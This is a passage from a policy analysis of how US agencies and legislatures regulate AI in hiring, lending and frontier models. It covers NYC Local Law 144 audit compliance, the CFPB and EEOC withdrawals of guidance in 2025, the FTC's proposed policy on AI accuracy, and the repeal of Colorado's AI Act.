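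The settlement reached so many creators because YouTube controlled the tools they all used. The closest parallel in AI would be an order against a company whose model runs inside thousands of other products, rather than one against a small seller like DoNotPay. The agency also had an unusually specific statute, and it told creators they could owe up to $42,530 for each mislabeled video. An AI developer facing a first charge of unfairness under section 5 has far less to fear. The YouTube case is therefore good evidence of how a large penalty and a binding order can affect a platform, but it is poor evidence of the effect of a warning.

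The settlement was meant to stop companies from tracking children, but the figures on videos and views do not measure how much better off children were without the tracking. A similar study of AI would need to measure both the harm an agency wanted to prevent and the useful products that disappeared.

### Workplace reviews and discrimination lawsuits

The longest record of federal enforcement against discrimination concerns hiring and promotion decisions made by people. In *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, Kalev and Dobbin (2006) asked whether government reviews and lawsuits had helped women and minorities become managers. The Labor Department, not the EEOC, conducted the reviews, using its power to check whether federal contractors were meeting their duty to recruit and promote fairly. A contractor that failed could lose its government business.

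Kalev and Dobbin compared changes in management at workplaces that faced a review or a lawsuit with changes at workplaces that faced neither. Reviews had stronger and longer-lasting effects than lawsuits. They argue that reviewers made employers change routines, such as how they advertised jobs and recorded promotions, and that the new routines continued after the reviewers left. A lawsuit, in their account, mainly makes discrimination more expensive. The government did not choose its targets at random, so the workplaces it reviewed may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

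In line with this result, lenders told Black and colleagues that they had testing programs because of regular examinations rather than lawsuits. The result suggests that the CFPB's examiners had a better chance of changing credit models than the EEOC had of changing hiring software, and that private suits like *Mobley v. Workday* may be a weak substitute for inspections, even if the plaintiffs win.

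Interview studies have often found that employers resist after a lawsuit, while statistical studies have found that workforces sometimes become more diverse. Knight, Dobbin and Kalev (2022), in *Under the Radar*, attribute the difference to employers' visibility. Large, well-known employers want to be seen to support equal opportunity, so they respond to a suit by hiring and promoting more women and minorities. Small, less visible employers have less reason to do so. Their managers are more likely to resent the suit, and some retaliate against the employees who complained.

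Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a lawsuit would change a vendor like Workday, which is named in news coverage of its case, more than an obscure company selling the same kind of tool. But visibility works differently when software makes the decision. Outsiders can embarrass a company by publicizing how many women it has promoted to management, but they cannot count how many women a vendor's model ranked too low. Retaliation is also less likely, since a rejected applicant usually has no job at the company to lose.

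In a 2021 review of research on civil rights enforcement, Dobbin and Kalev found that regulators and judges had often approved employers' compliance measures that did not work or made matters worse. An agency or court could make the same mistake with bias audits by accepting a report that contains the right ratios without checking whether the software changed. The workplace studies avoided this problem by measuring who became a manager.

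### Overdraft fees and public pressure

The fall in bank overdraft fees is the closest the CFPB has come to changing an industry by publicity alone. A bank charges an overdraft fee when it covers a payment larger than the customer's balance. On December 1, 2021, the bureau published research on how heavily banks relied on these fees, and its director promised closer scrutiny. Capital One announced the same day that it would stop charging them. In January 2022, Bank of America said it would cut its fee from $35 to $10. By the bureau's count, banks earned about half as much from overdraft and bounced-payment fees in 2023 as in 2019, though no new rule limiting the fees had taken effect.

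The timing suggests that the CFPB helped, but Ally Bank had already dropped its overdraft fee in June 2021, and online banks were winning customers by advertising accounts without fees. Banks also collected less in overdraft fees during the pandemic, when government payments left many customers with more money in their accounts. Capital One almost certainly did not make its decision in the hours after the bureau's announcement, though it may have expected the announcement.

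Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets can serve as a comparison group for the larger banks that the CFPB examines, because they must also report their overdraft revenue. If pressure from the bureau caused the decline in overdraft fees, fees should have fallen faster at a bank with $12 billion than at one with $8 billion, whereas competition should have lowered them at a similar rate at both. The comparison would still miss some of the bureau's influence, because a smaller bank may copy a larger one or expect to pass $10 billion soon.

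Even if the CFPB deserves most of the credit, overdraft fees were an unusually easy target. The fee was a single number that customers, reporters and rival banks could all see, and a bank could change it without rebuilding anything. A developer can withdraw a false accuracy claim for an AI product almost as easily, but building a fairer credit model takes far more work, and customers would never notice the difference.

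### Measuring AI companies against a comparison group

A study of this kind on AI would start with a signal that has a definite date and a limited reach. Operation AI Comply, the FTC's September 2024 sweep, is a good candidate because public archives hold old versions of companies' websites. Researchers could compare 1,000 small companies that sell AI products mainly to Americans with 1,000 similar companies that sell mainly in other countries. They would record whether each company's website gave an accuracy figure without mentioning any test, at several dates before and after the sweep.

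Suppose the share with such claims fell 12 points among the American sellers, from 40% to 28%, and 6 points among the others, from 38% to 32%. The estimated effect of the sweep would be the difference, a 6-point reduction. That would be just large enough to rule out chance by the usual standard with 1,000 companies in each group, but not with 400. A study of a few dozen well-known companies could easily miss a real effect of this size.

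The earlier dates would show whether the two groups had been changing in the same way before September 2024. If they had not, the comparison would not be a reliable measure of the effect. If foreign sellers also read American law firms' alerts and responded to them, the effect would look smaller than it was. It would look larger if something else happened only in the United States that autumn, such as a wave of private suits over false advertising.

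Testing the systems themselves is harder. For hiring software, researchers could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in age or in a gap in work history, much as the applicant who exposed iTutorGroup did with her birth date. They could then compare vendors that sell in the United States with vendors that don't. But they would need results from before the EEOC published its advice in 2022 and 2023, and they can't test the 2021 version of a model now unless the vendor kept it. To study the next signal, researchers therefore have to start testing before the agency sends it.

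In lending, the CFPB examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and public mortgage data show applicants' race and whether they were refused. A researcher could check whether, after the CFPB began asking about less discriminatory models, the racial gap in approvals narrowed faster at banks just above that threshold than at banks just below it. Other regulators also inspect the smaller banks, so this would measure the added effect of CFPB examiners, not the effect of inspection in general.

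An agency could produce the strongest evidence itself. The FTC already sends warning letters in batches, as it did over fake reviews. It could list companies with doubtful AI claims, write to a randomly chosen half, and wait six months before writing to the rest. Comparing the two groups during those six months would measure the letters' effect. The delay would leave some customers exposed to false claims for longer, but an agency with too few staff to pursue every company at once has to delay some cases anyway.

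## How fast agency signals act, compared with legislation

Agencies usually respond publicly to a problem before legislatures do, because an agency can write and send a batch of warning letters in a few weeks, while a bill can take years to become law. But agencies are often no faster at producing a binding result, because most agency signals bind nobody and a consent order binds only the company that signed it.

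### Four delays, with dates

After someone notices a harm, an agency or legislature takes time to respond publicly. The response may take more time to gain legal force. Officials then need time to enforce it, and companies need time to change what they do. Outsiders can measure these four delays only if they start counting from a date they can check.

For hiring software, a reasonable starting date is October 2018, when Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". For credit models, it is July 2020, when the CFPB published a blog post discussing the difficulty of explaining AI decisions. For DoNotPay, it is January 2022, when the company made its promise to the State Bar of California, although the FTC's order also required notice to people who had subscribed in 2021.

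It is harder to measure how long three state laws on the most advanced models took, because lawmakers wrote them mainly to prevent disasters that had not happened. The table counts California's SB 53 from an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act from its introduction. For Illinois's SB 315, it gives only the date of signature.

| Example | Harm noticed to signal or law | Then to legal force | Then to first enforcement | Then to changed practice |
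|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB circular on credit models | 22 months (July 2020 to May 2022) | None, since the duty already applied | About a year (examinations in 2023) | New policies and validation reports by January 2025 |
| EEOC documents on hiring software | 43 months to the first (May 2022), 55 to the second (May 2023) | Never | Never | None traceable before the EEOC withdrew them in 2025 |
| FTC case against DoNotPay | 32 months (January 2022 to September 2024) | 5 months (final order, February 2025) | The order was the enforcement | Unknown |
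| FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others | 2 to 3 months (July to September 2026) | 2 weeks (compulsory demands in October) | No case by early December | More incident reports, cause unclear |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | 38 months (October 2018 to December 2021) | 13 months (January 2023) | 6 months until enforcement could begin (July 2023) | A few published audits by August 2023 |
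| California's SB 53 | 20 months (February 2024 to September 2025) | 3 months (January 2026) | No public case apparent | Published safety frameworks, some before January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 9 months (March to December 2025) | 12 months (January 2027) | Not yet possible | Too early |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | About 6 months (January 2027) | Not yet possible | Independent audits due from 2028 |

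The FTC's 2026 investigation is the best example of how fast an agency can act. The FTC issued a compulsory demand for documents about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, which is faster than any legislature could have acted. The 2023 joint statement also came quickly, five months after ChatGPT's release.

On hiring software, though, a city council acted before the federal agency. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Council Bill Would Regulate Use of Algorithms in Hiring* (2020) reports that Council Member Laurie Cumbo's bill to regulate hiring algorithms reached the New York City Council on February 27, 2020. The EEOC announced an AI initiative in October 2021, less than two weeks before the council passed the bill, and published its first document the following May. It could have published that document in 2019, since it needed no new power to do so.

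Agencies have a weaker record on binding results. The FTC needed 37 months from the state bar's objections to get a final order against DoNotPay, and 32 months from the first press reports to get one against Cox Media Group. Local Law 144 took 57 months from the Amazon report to the start of enforcement, but it applied to every employer in the city that used a covered tool. SB 53 took effect 23 months after the first bill, faster than either FTC case.

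Chatbots for teenagers allow a closer comparison, because the FTC and California were responding to the same harm. The FTC sent its orders to chatbot companies 11 months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and California enacted SB 243 a month later. People injured by a violation of that law have been able to sue since January 2026, while the FTC appears to have published nothing from its study.

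The CFPB circular did not have to wait for legal force because it relied on a statute Congress had passed in the 1970s. An agency can act quickly when an existing statute covers the conduct and the agency has staff who can check compliance. Without such a statute, the agency has no requirement to enforce. For example, no federal law required employers to publish the results of bias tests, so the EEOC could only suggest that employers ask their vendors about testing.

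How quickly a new statute gains force depends partly on how much it leaves undefined. SB 53 took effect 94 days after the governor signed it. It requires a handful of large developers to publish safety frameworks, which several already did voluntarily, and to report critical incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the payments news site The Paypers. SB 315 will require annual independent audits, but only from 2028, about a year and a half after the governor signed it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

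New York City had the harder task of defining a "bias audit" for thousands of employers. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published draft rules in September and December 2022, held a hearing on each, and adopted the final version in April 2023, after the law had formally taken effect. Illinois has since had the same difficulty with its own law on AI in employment. Employers there have had to notify workers about AI since January 2026, but the state postponed its rules on how to do so, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

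### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force long enough for researchers to check what it achieved. It bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use is a separate violation.

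The auditor compares groups' selection rates, as the four-fifths rule does, and reports the result as an impact ratio. In the rule that accompanies the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the department describes this calculation as consistent with the EEOC's 1978 guidelines. The city thus required a method taken from nonbinding federal guidance. It did not adopt the guidelines' four-fifths threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although applicants may sue under other laws.

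The rule's worked example shows how much an audit can miss. A tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. The auditor leaves out another 250 people the tool assessed because the employer didn't know their sex or race. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, counting those 22 would lower the ratio below 0.8. The tool also selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79, but the public might never see that figure because an auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

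For tools that give a score, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above it. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92, which is close to parity. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

### How many employers published an audit

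Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted a bias audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

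Other searches also found few audits. In September 2023, two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black could find results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen audits in the first six months. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report they cite found that more than 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software, though not all of it scores people.

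All these counts are probably too low. The city keeps no central collection of audits, employers post them on hard-to-find pages of their websites, and some replace last year's report with the new one at the same web address. Wright and colleagues drew their sample from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Even so, if a trained searcher can't find an audit in half an hour, most applicants wouldn't either.

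Of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. A lawyer could reasonably advise an employer not to publish a low ratio, because it helps anyone suing for discrimination and the city doesn't protect employers from such suits in return for publishing.

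### Who decides whether the law applies

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rule, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two employers buy the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 40% of the weight in choosing whom to interview, and gives a written test and a recruiter's rating 30% each. That employer needs an audit, but the other, which weights all three equally, doesn't, even though the two will interview nearly the same people. Outsiders can't see these weights, and an employer can change them in an afternoon.

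Employers used this freedom. The researchers wrote to the employers in the study, and of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some had posted statements that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". The public can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest are breaking the law.

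One of the 26 employers said it had stopped using such tools for New York City jobs to comply with the law, but still used them elsewhere. This is the clearest change in practice that anyone has traced to the law, because the employer's other locations serve as a comparison. However, it is only one employer's account, and dropping a tool does not necessarily make hiring fairer. Hardly any employer would have published audit tables without the law, but those tables are paperwork. Nobody has measured whether fewer applicants suffered discrimination.

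The frontier AI statutes give companies less room to exempt themselves, because whether a developer earns more than $500 million is harder to dispute than whether an employer treated a score as only one factor among several.

### How the city enforced it

The department waited for complaints, much as the EEOC does. In June 2025 its commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that it had received few complaints about the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said the department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new money for the job when the law passed. She promised to continue an "education-first approach". Her account of the law's first two years mentioned roundtables and published answers to common questions, but no fines.

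That December the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings for July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the public disclosures of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's 311 help line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The scarcity of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers were breaking the law.

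An employer that expected this level of enforcement had little financial reason to comply. A year of daily violations could cost at most $547,500. If the employer thought it had a 1% chance of paying that, its expected loss was about $5,500, compared with $50,000 a year for the audit in the earlier invented example. So a binding law with small fines and no inspections can give a company less reason to act than a nonbinding circular from an agency with examiners. Black and colleagues found that recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination almost never include routine examinations, which lenders credited for their own testing.

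Serious enforcement may now be starting. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau under Lina Khan, and the city has given him more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list the hiring tools they use before the department asks. If the first serious cases come in 2027, they will come more than three years after enforcement could have begun.

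### Preparing for a law before it passes

The table measures responses to a statute from the day it became law, but companies hear about a bill much sooner. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020), an alert to the law firm's clients, appeared 15 days after the council bill was introduced and more than three years before enforcement began. A bill can therefore act as a signal, much as an agency's guidance does.

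Waiting is usually cheaper, though. Suppose early preparation costs a company $100,000, and a rushed effort after the bill passes costs $150,000. Preparing early is worthwhile only if the chance of passage is above two thirds. Most bills are never that likely to pass, and a company can't prepare for all of the nearly 100 state chatbot bills that Ambrose counted. Early preparation makes more sense when it has other uses. An employer that also fears a suit like *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, gets some value from a bias audit even if the bill fails.

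Most preparation is therefore likely to happen between passage and the effective date, and the evidence for Local Law 144 fits this. Wright and colleagues found 19 audit reports within a month of the start of enforcement. Audits take time to commission, so most of these employers and vendors must have started earlier. Five of the reports came from software vendors, which the law does not cover. The vendors presumably published them because their customers needed audits or might prefer a vendor that had one.

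Large AI developers have also acted before a deadline. Anthropic published its compliance framework for SB 53 on December 19, 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. The company had had a public, voluntary safety policy since 2023, so the law probably changed its obligations more than its practice. New York has already opened registration under the RAISE Act, and in November 2026 the state attorney general set up a unit to protect residents from harms caused by AI (Compliance Week, *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down*, 2026). A developer could take the unit as a sign that the state intends to enforce its AI laws, whereas New York City's employers had little reason to expect enforcement in 2023.

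Managers may also react to a bill that never becomes law. In the 2019 survey experiment, reading about the Algorithmic Accountability Act led them to plan fewer uses of AI. However, they had read that it should take effect the following year, and real bills are far less certain to become law.

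## What lasts when an agency or a legislature changes course

Between January and May 2025, the EEOC and the CFPB withdrew nearly everything they had published about AI in hiring and lending. Companies that had changed their software or started testing it in response had to decide whether to continue. A year later, Colorado repealed the first broad state law on AI before it had taken effect, so companies that had waited for legislation instead of trusting guidance could not count on a law lasting either.

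### What the agencies withdrew

President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. The EEOC then took down both of its documents on hiring software, along with a December 2024 fact sheet on wearable devices that track employees, according to law firm Cooley's alert *Gone but Not Forgotten*. The Labor Department removed three documents, including one in which it told federal contractors to watch whether their AI disadvantaged protected groups. The EEOC pages were still missing on March 21, 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). One page on AI and disability remained, with a video and several dead links.

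Removing the guidance changed nobody's legal duties, because it had never created any. Title VII and the Americans with Disabilities Act still cover hiring software, and rejected applicants can still sue. The 1978 guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, were also still in force in March. The Justice Department's June opinion that those guidelines are unconstitutional does not bind judges. Employers did lose an official explanation of how existing law applies to hiring software, which matters most to small firms that can't pay a lawyer to explain it.

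The EEOC also left in place its enforcement plan for 2024 to 2028, which names AI in hiring as a priority. Cooley pointed out that only a vote of the commissioners could change it, and in early 2025 the EEOC had too few commissioners to hold one. It regained a quorum that October. Five months later the plan was still on its website, while the chair's stated priorities did not include AI. An employer wondering whether to expect an EEOC case would have learned more from the chair's speeches than from the plan.

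The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on May 12, 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars on AI credit decisions, and a third from 2024 on the background reports and algorithmic scores that employers buy about workers. The bureau gave one general reason for all 67 withdrawals, that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the burden of compliance. It did not argue that it had misread the law on credit refusals. Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, but the withdrawal removed the official warning that they must validate the software they use to find those reasons.

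The change to Regulation B went much further, because it rewrote a binding rule. An executive order of April 2025 had told agencies to stop relying on disparate impact wherever they could. The CFPB proposed the change that November, took comments, and removed the effects test in April 2026. A future bureau that wants to restore the test will have to go through the same procedure.

Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and ask a judge to read the statute differently from the bureau. But the Act also limits the threat to lenders in two ways. It caps punitive damages in a class action at the lesser of $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, although actual damages have no cap. It also protects a lender that acted in good faith in conformity with an official rule, even if the bureau later rescinds the rule or a court strikes it down. Lenders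 will argue that this protection covers anyone who stopped testing for disparate impact after April 2026. Borrowers can reply that a rule that only drops a theory of liability does not require lenders to do anything, so there is nothing to conform to. Mortgage lenders have less protection because they are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers disparate impact.

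| What ended | How long it lasted | How it ended | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC advice on disability and hiring software (2022) | 32 months | Removed from the website | The disability statute and private suits |
| EEOC advice on disparate impact in hiring software (2023) | 20 months | Removed from the website | Title VII and private suits |
| CFPB circular on complex credit models (2022) | Almost 3 years | Withdrawal notice | The duty to give specific reasons |
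| CFPB circular on sample forms (2023) | 20 months | Withdrawal notice | The duty to give specific reasons |
| CFPB circular on algorithmic scores for workers (2024) | 6 months | Withdrawal notice | The Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| Effects test in Regulation B | Decades | New rule after public comment | The statute, whose meaning courts must settle |
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | 2 years, never in force | Repeal | A narrower law from January 2027 |

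### Guidance aimed at state law

In July 2026 the FTC published proposed guidance that could discourage companies from reducing bias. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain how the FTC Act applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Both commissioners voted to publish the resulting proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for comment.

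Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasoning. The FTC assumes that AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to do what the user asks as accurately as the technology allows, so customers reasonably expect this. In its view, a company that steers its system toward a goal users did not request and would not expect misleads them unless it tells them. The FTC adds that complying with a state law is no defense, and that federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law to the extent that it requires a company to deceive.

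Under the proposal, ordinary errors caused by the technology's limits are not deceptive, although a false claim about how often they happen may be. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing the other goal prominently and persistently enough to change what users expect, which a line in the terms of service would not do.

Suppose a vendor tells employers that its software ranks applicants by predicted job performance. Illinois makes employers liable for AI that has a discriminatory effect, so the vendor retrains the model to narrow the gap between groups, which makes it slightly less accurate. Under the FTC's theory, the vendor has deceived the employers unless it tells them what it did. But Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex, so a carelessly worded disclosure could become evidence in a suit by applicants who think the software marked them down. The vendor's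 lawyers might find it safer to leave the gap as it is, at least where no state law forbids it.

#### The critics

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on technology and free expression, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that a language model has no neutral version for a company to depart from. After the initial training on text, developers must teach the model how to answer, which always involves choices about what a good answer is. The groups wrote that accuracy is a clear idea for software that reads medical scans, less clear for software that evaluates job applications, and incoherent for a chatbot as a whole.

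They also objected that the FTC was reversing its normal remedy. In its earlier AI cases, a company that made a false claim had to stop making it. Under the proposal, a company would have to build its product to match the FTC's interpretation of how the company had described it, or publish a disclaimer. They noted that the FTC cited no survey or complaint showing what consumers expect. In its footnotes, the FTC quoted xAI advertising its chatbot as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic advertising its chatbot as "safe, accurate, and secure", which suggests that customers can already see that developers have different aims.

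Opponents of the FTC's proposal argue that choosing what a model will say is editing, which the First Amendment protects. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), a column by Keith Fentonmiller, applies the proposal to Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes a Catholic view and also promises the truth. Users might not know how to reconcile the two, so even an open disclosure could fail the FTC's standard. Fentonmiller also recalls that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News over its "Fair and Balanced" slogan because the agency would have had to judge the news itself. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

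Consumer lawyers raised a different objection. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. CFPB examiners offered some evidence for this objection when they reported finding credit models that reduced disparities and predicted about as well as the originals. If a fairer model is equally accurate, the vendor has no loss of accuracy to disclose.

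The FTC's theory is most plausible for a narrow product sold on a measurable promise, like the hiring software in the example, and least plausible for a general chatbot. The agency's claim about state law is weaker than its claim about deception. A vendor that discloses what it did can satisfy both Illinois and the FTC, and the three groups point out that the FTC has not identified any state law that forbids such a disclosure. They add that a policy statement can't override state law by itself, since a court would have to agree in an actual case.

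#### The proposal's status and effect

Comments on the FTC's proposal closed on July 31, 2026. The Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned clients that adoption would create enforcement risk for customers who adapt a model as well as for its developer. Another firm, BCLP, advised clients to review their AI tools and disclosures. However, no developer appears to have announced a change to a model because of the proposal.

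The FTC proposal is most likely to have an effect inside companies. In 2023, an employee who wanted a bias audit could cite the agencies' joint statement to whoever controlled the budget. A colleague who wants to cancel the audit can now cite the FTC. The proposal does not mention canceling audits, and an audit alone does not change any output, but managers who are already looking for savings may not read the proposal that closely.

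### What carried on

The FTC has continued to bring cases over false claims about AI through the change of administration. Public Knowledge and its co-authors list five as examples of what they consider proper use of the agency's powers. The FTC announced the cases against DoNotPay and Evolv, which makes security scanners, under Lina Khan. It sued Air AI under Ferguson, who had voted for the DoNotPay case as a commissioner. A company that exaggerates what its product can do has faced roughly the same risk since September 2024, because both parties oppose fraud and proving it requires no new legal theory.

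Orders against single companies have mostly lasted too, but their 20-year terms do not guarantee it. Two commissioners canceled Rytr's order after a year. Court judgments are harder to undo. In 2024 Townstone Financial, a mortgage company, settled a CFPB lawsuit that accused it of discouraging Black applicants, and a federal judge entered the settlement as a judgment. In March 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, joined Townstone in asking the judge to throw out the judgment so that the bureau could return the $105,000 penalty. The judge refused that June, citing the public's interest in final judgments. The case did not involve AI, but an AI company that settles in court also takes on a duty that the agency cannot cancel alone.

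Private litigation also continued, above all *Mobley v. Workday*, in which the plaintiffs still rely on legal arguments that the EEOC supported in 2024.

State officials have taken up some of the federal agencies' legal theories. In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, Massachusetts's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. Her allegations, which would have been familiar to a CFPB examiner in 2024, were that Earnest had not tested its AI underwriting model for disparate impact and had sent applicants inaccurate reasons for denials. Earnest agreed to test its models.

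#### Federal advice in state law

New York City provides the clearest example of a government turning federal guidance into law, since it built its bias audit on the selection-rate comparison in the 1978 guidelines. California's case looks similar at first. Its rules on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025, eight months after the EEOC removed its advice. National Law Review summarizes them:

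- an employer may not use a system that discriminates, whether intentionally or through disparate impact;
- evidence of bias testing is relevant when someone sues;
- a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent;
- employers must keep related records for four years.

Under California's rules, a tool that measures reaction time or dexterity may also discriminate against people with disabilities unless the employer offers an accommodation. The EEOC gave very similar advice in 2022, but California's civil rights regulators had published their first draft that March, two months before the EEOC's first document. Both agencies were probably drawing on the same older disability law and research. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the EEOC influenced California, even though employers there must now follow much of what the EEOC recommended.

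Illinois's law, in force since January 2026, also covers discriminatory effects, and repeat offenders can owe up to $70,000 per violation. Texas's statute instead forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. For a vendor that sells one product nationwide, it is usually cheaper to meet the strictest standard than to maintain two versions, so California and Illinois may influence what employers in Texas buy.

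### Whether companies still test for bias

No published study appears to compare bias testing at the same lenders or employers before and after the withdrawals of 2025. Black and colleagues interviewed people who described how lenders tested, but those interviews do not show how many lenders have since cut back. Lawyers' advice is also weak evidence of whether testing has continued. Cooley told employers in early 2025 to continue their AI compliance programs, but firms that sell compliance advice would be expected to recommend that. Workday's public assurances about its own testing are weak evidence too, because it is defending a lawsuit over whether its software discriminates.

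Given the incentives, testing will probably decline more in lending than in hiring. The CFPB's signal to lenders was stronger than the one employers received, so its withdrawal removed more of the pressure to test. Lenders attributed their testing programs to the bureau's examinations, which it suspended in 2025 and later resumed in a less intensive form. The bureau also removed the legal theory behind the tests, and lenders can now claim a good-faith defense. Employers were never subject to such examinations. Title VII still contains its disparate-impact provisions, and the Workday case gives vendors a reason to worry that they didn't have in 2022.

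The decline may be slow even in lending. Keeping an existing program costs less than starting one, as in the earlier example of an audit worth maintaining but not worth starting. A fair lending team also has managers who will defend its budget. New lenders have no team or sunk cost, so the first sign of decline would probably be online lenders that launch without a testing program, which outsiders could not easily notice.

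### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI law shows how a statute can change over the same period. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed the first broad state law on AI despite his "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a report by the advocacy group EPIC. The law required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact and notify consumers. Companies had until February 2026 to prepare.

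Legislators failed to amend the law in their regular 2025 session, then postponed its effective date to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. As LawFuel recounts, a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement at the joint request of the parties, and legislators hurried to finish a replacement. The replacement passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, so the 2024 law never took effect.

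Colorado's replacement law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that it requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops impact assessments. In this respect the new law resembles the CFPB's position after 2025, under which lenders must explain their decisions but no longer have to look for disparities. Colorado's ordinary civil rights laws still forbid discrimination.

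Federal pressure may have hastened a repeal of the Colorado AI Act that would have happened anyway. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws among the concerns that led Colorado to form a committee on revising the law. But Polis already had doubts when he signed the original law, eight months before Trump took office, and the industry had lobbied against it throughout. The law's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The FTC's proposal cannot have contributed, because the agency published it about seven weeks after Polis signed the replacement. The FTC's announcement still used the original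 act as its example of a state law that coerces companies, although the proposal also criticizes the revised version.

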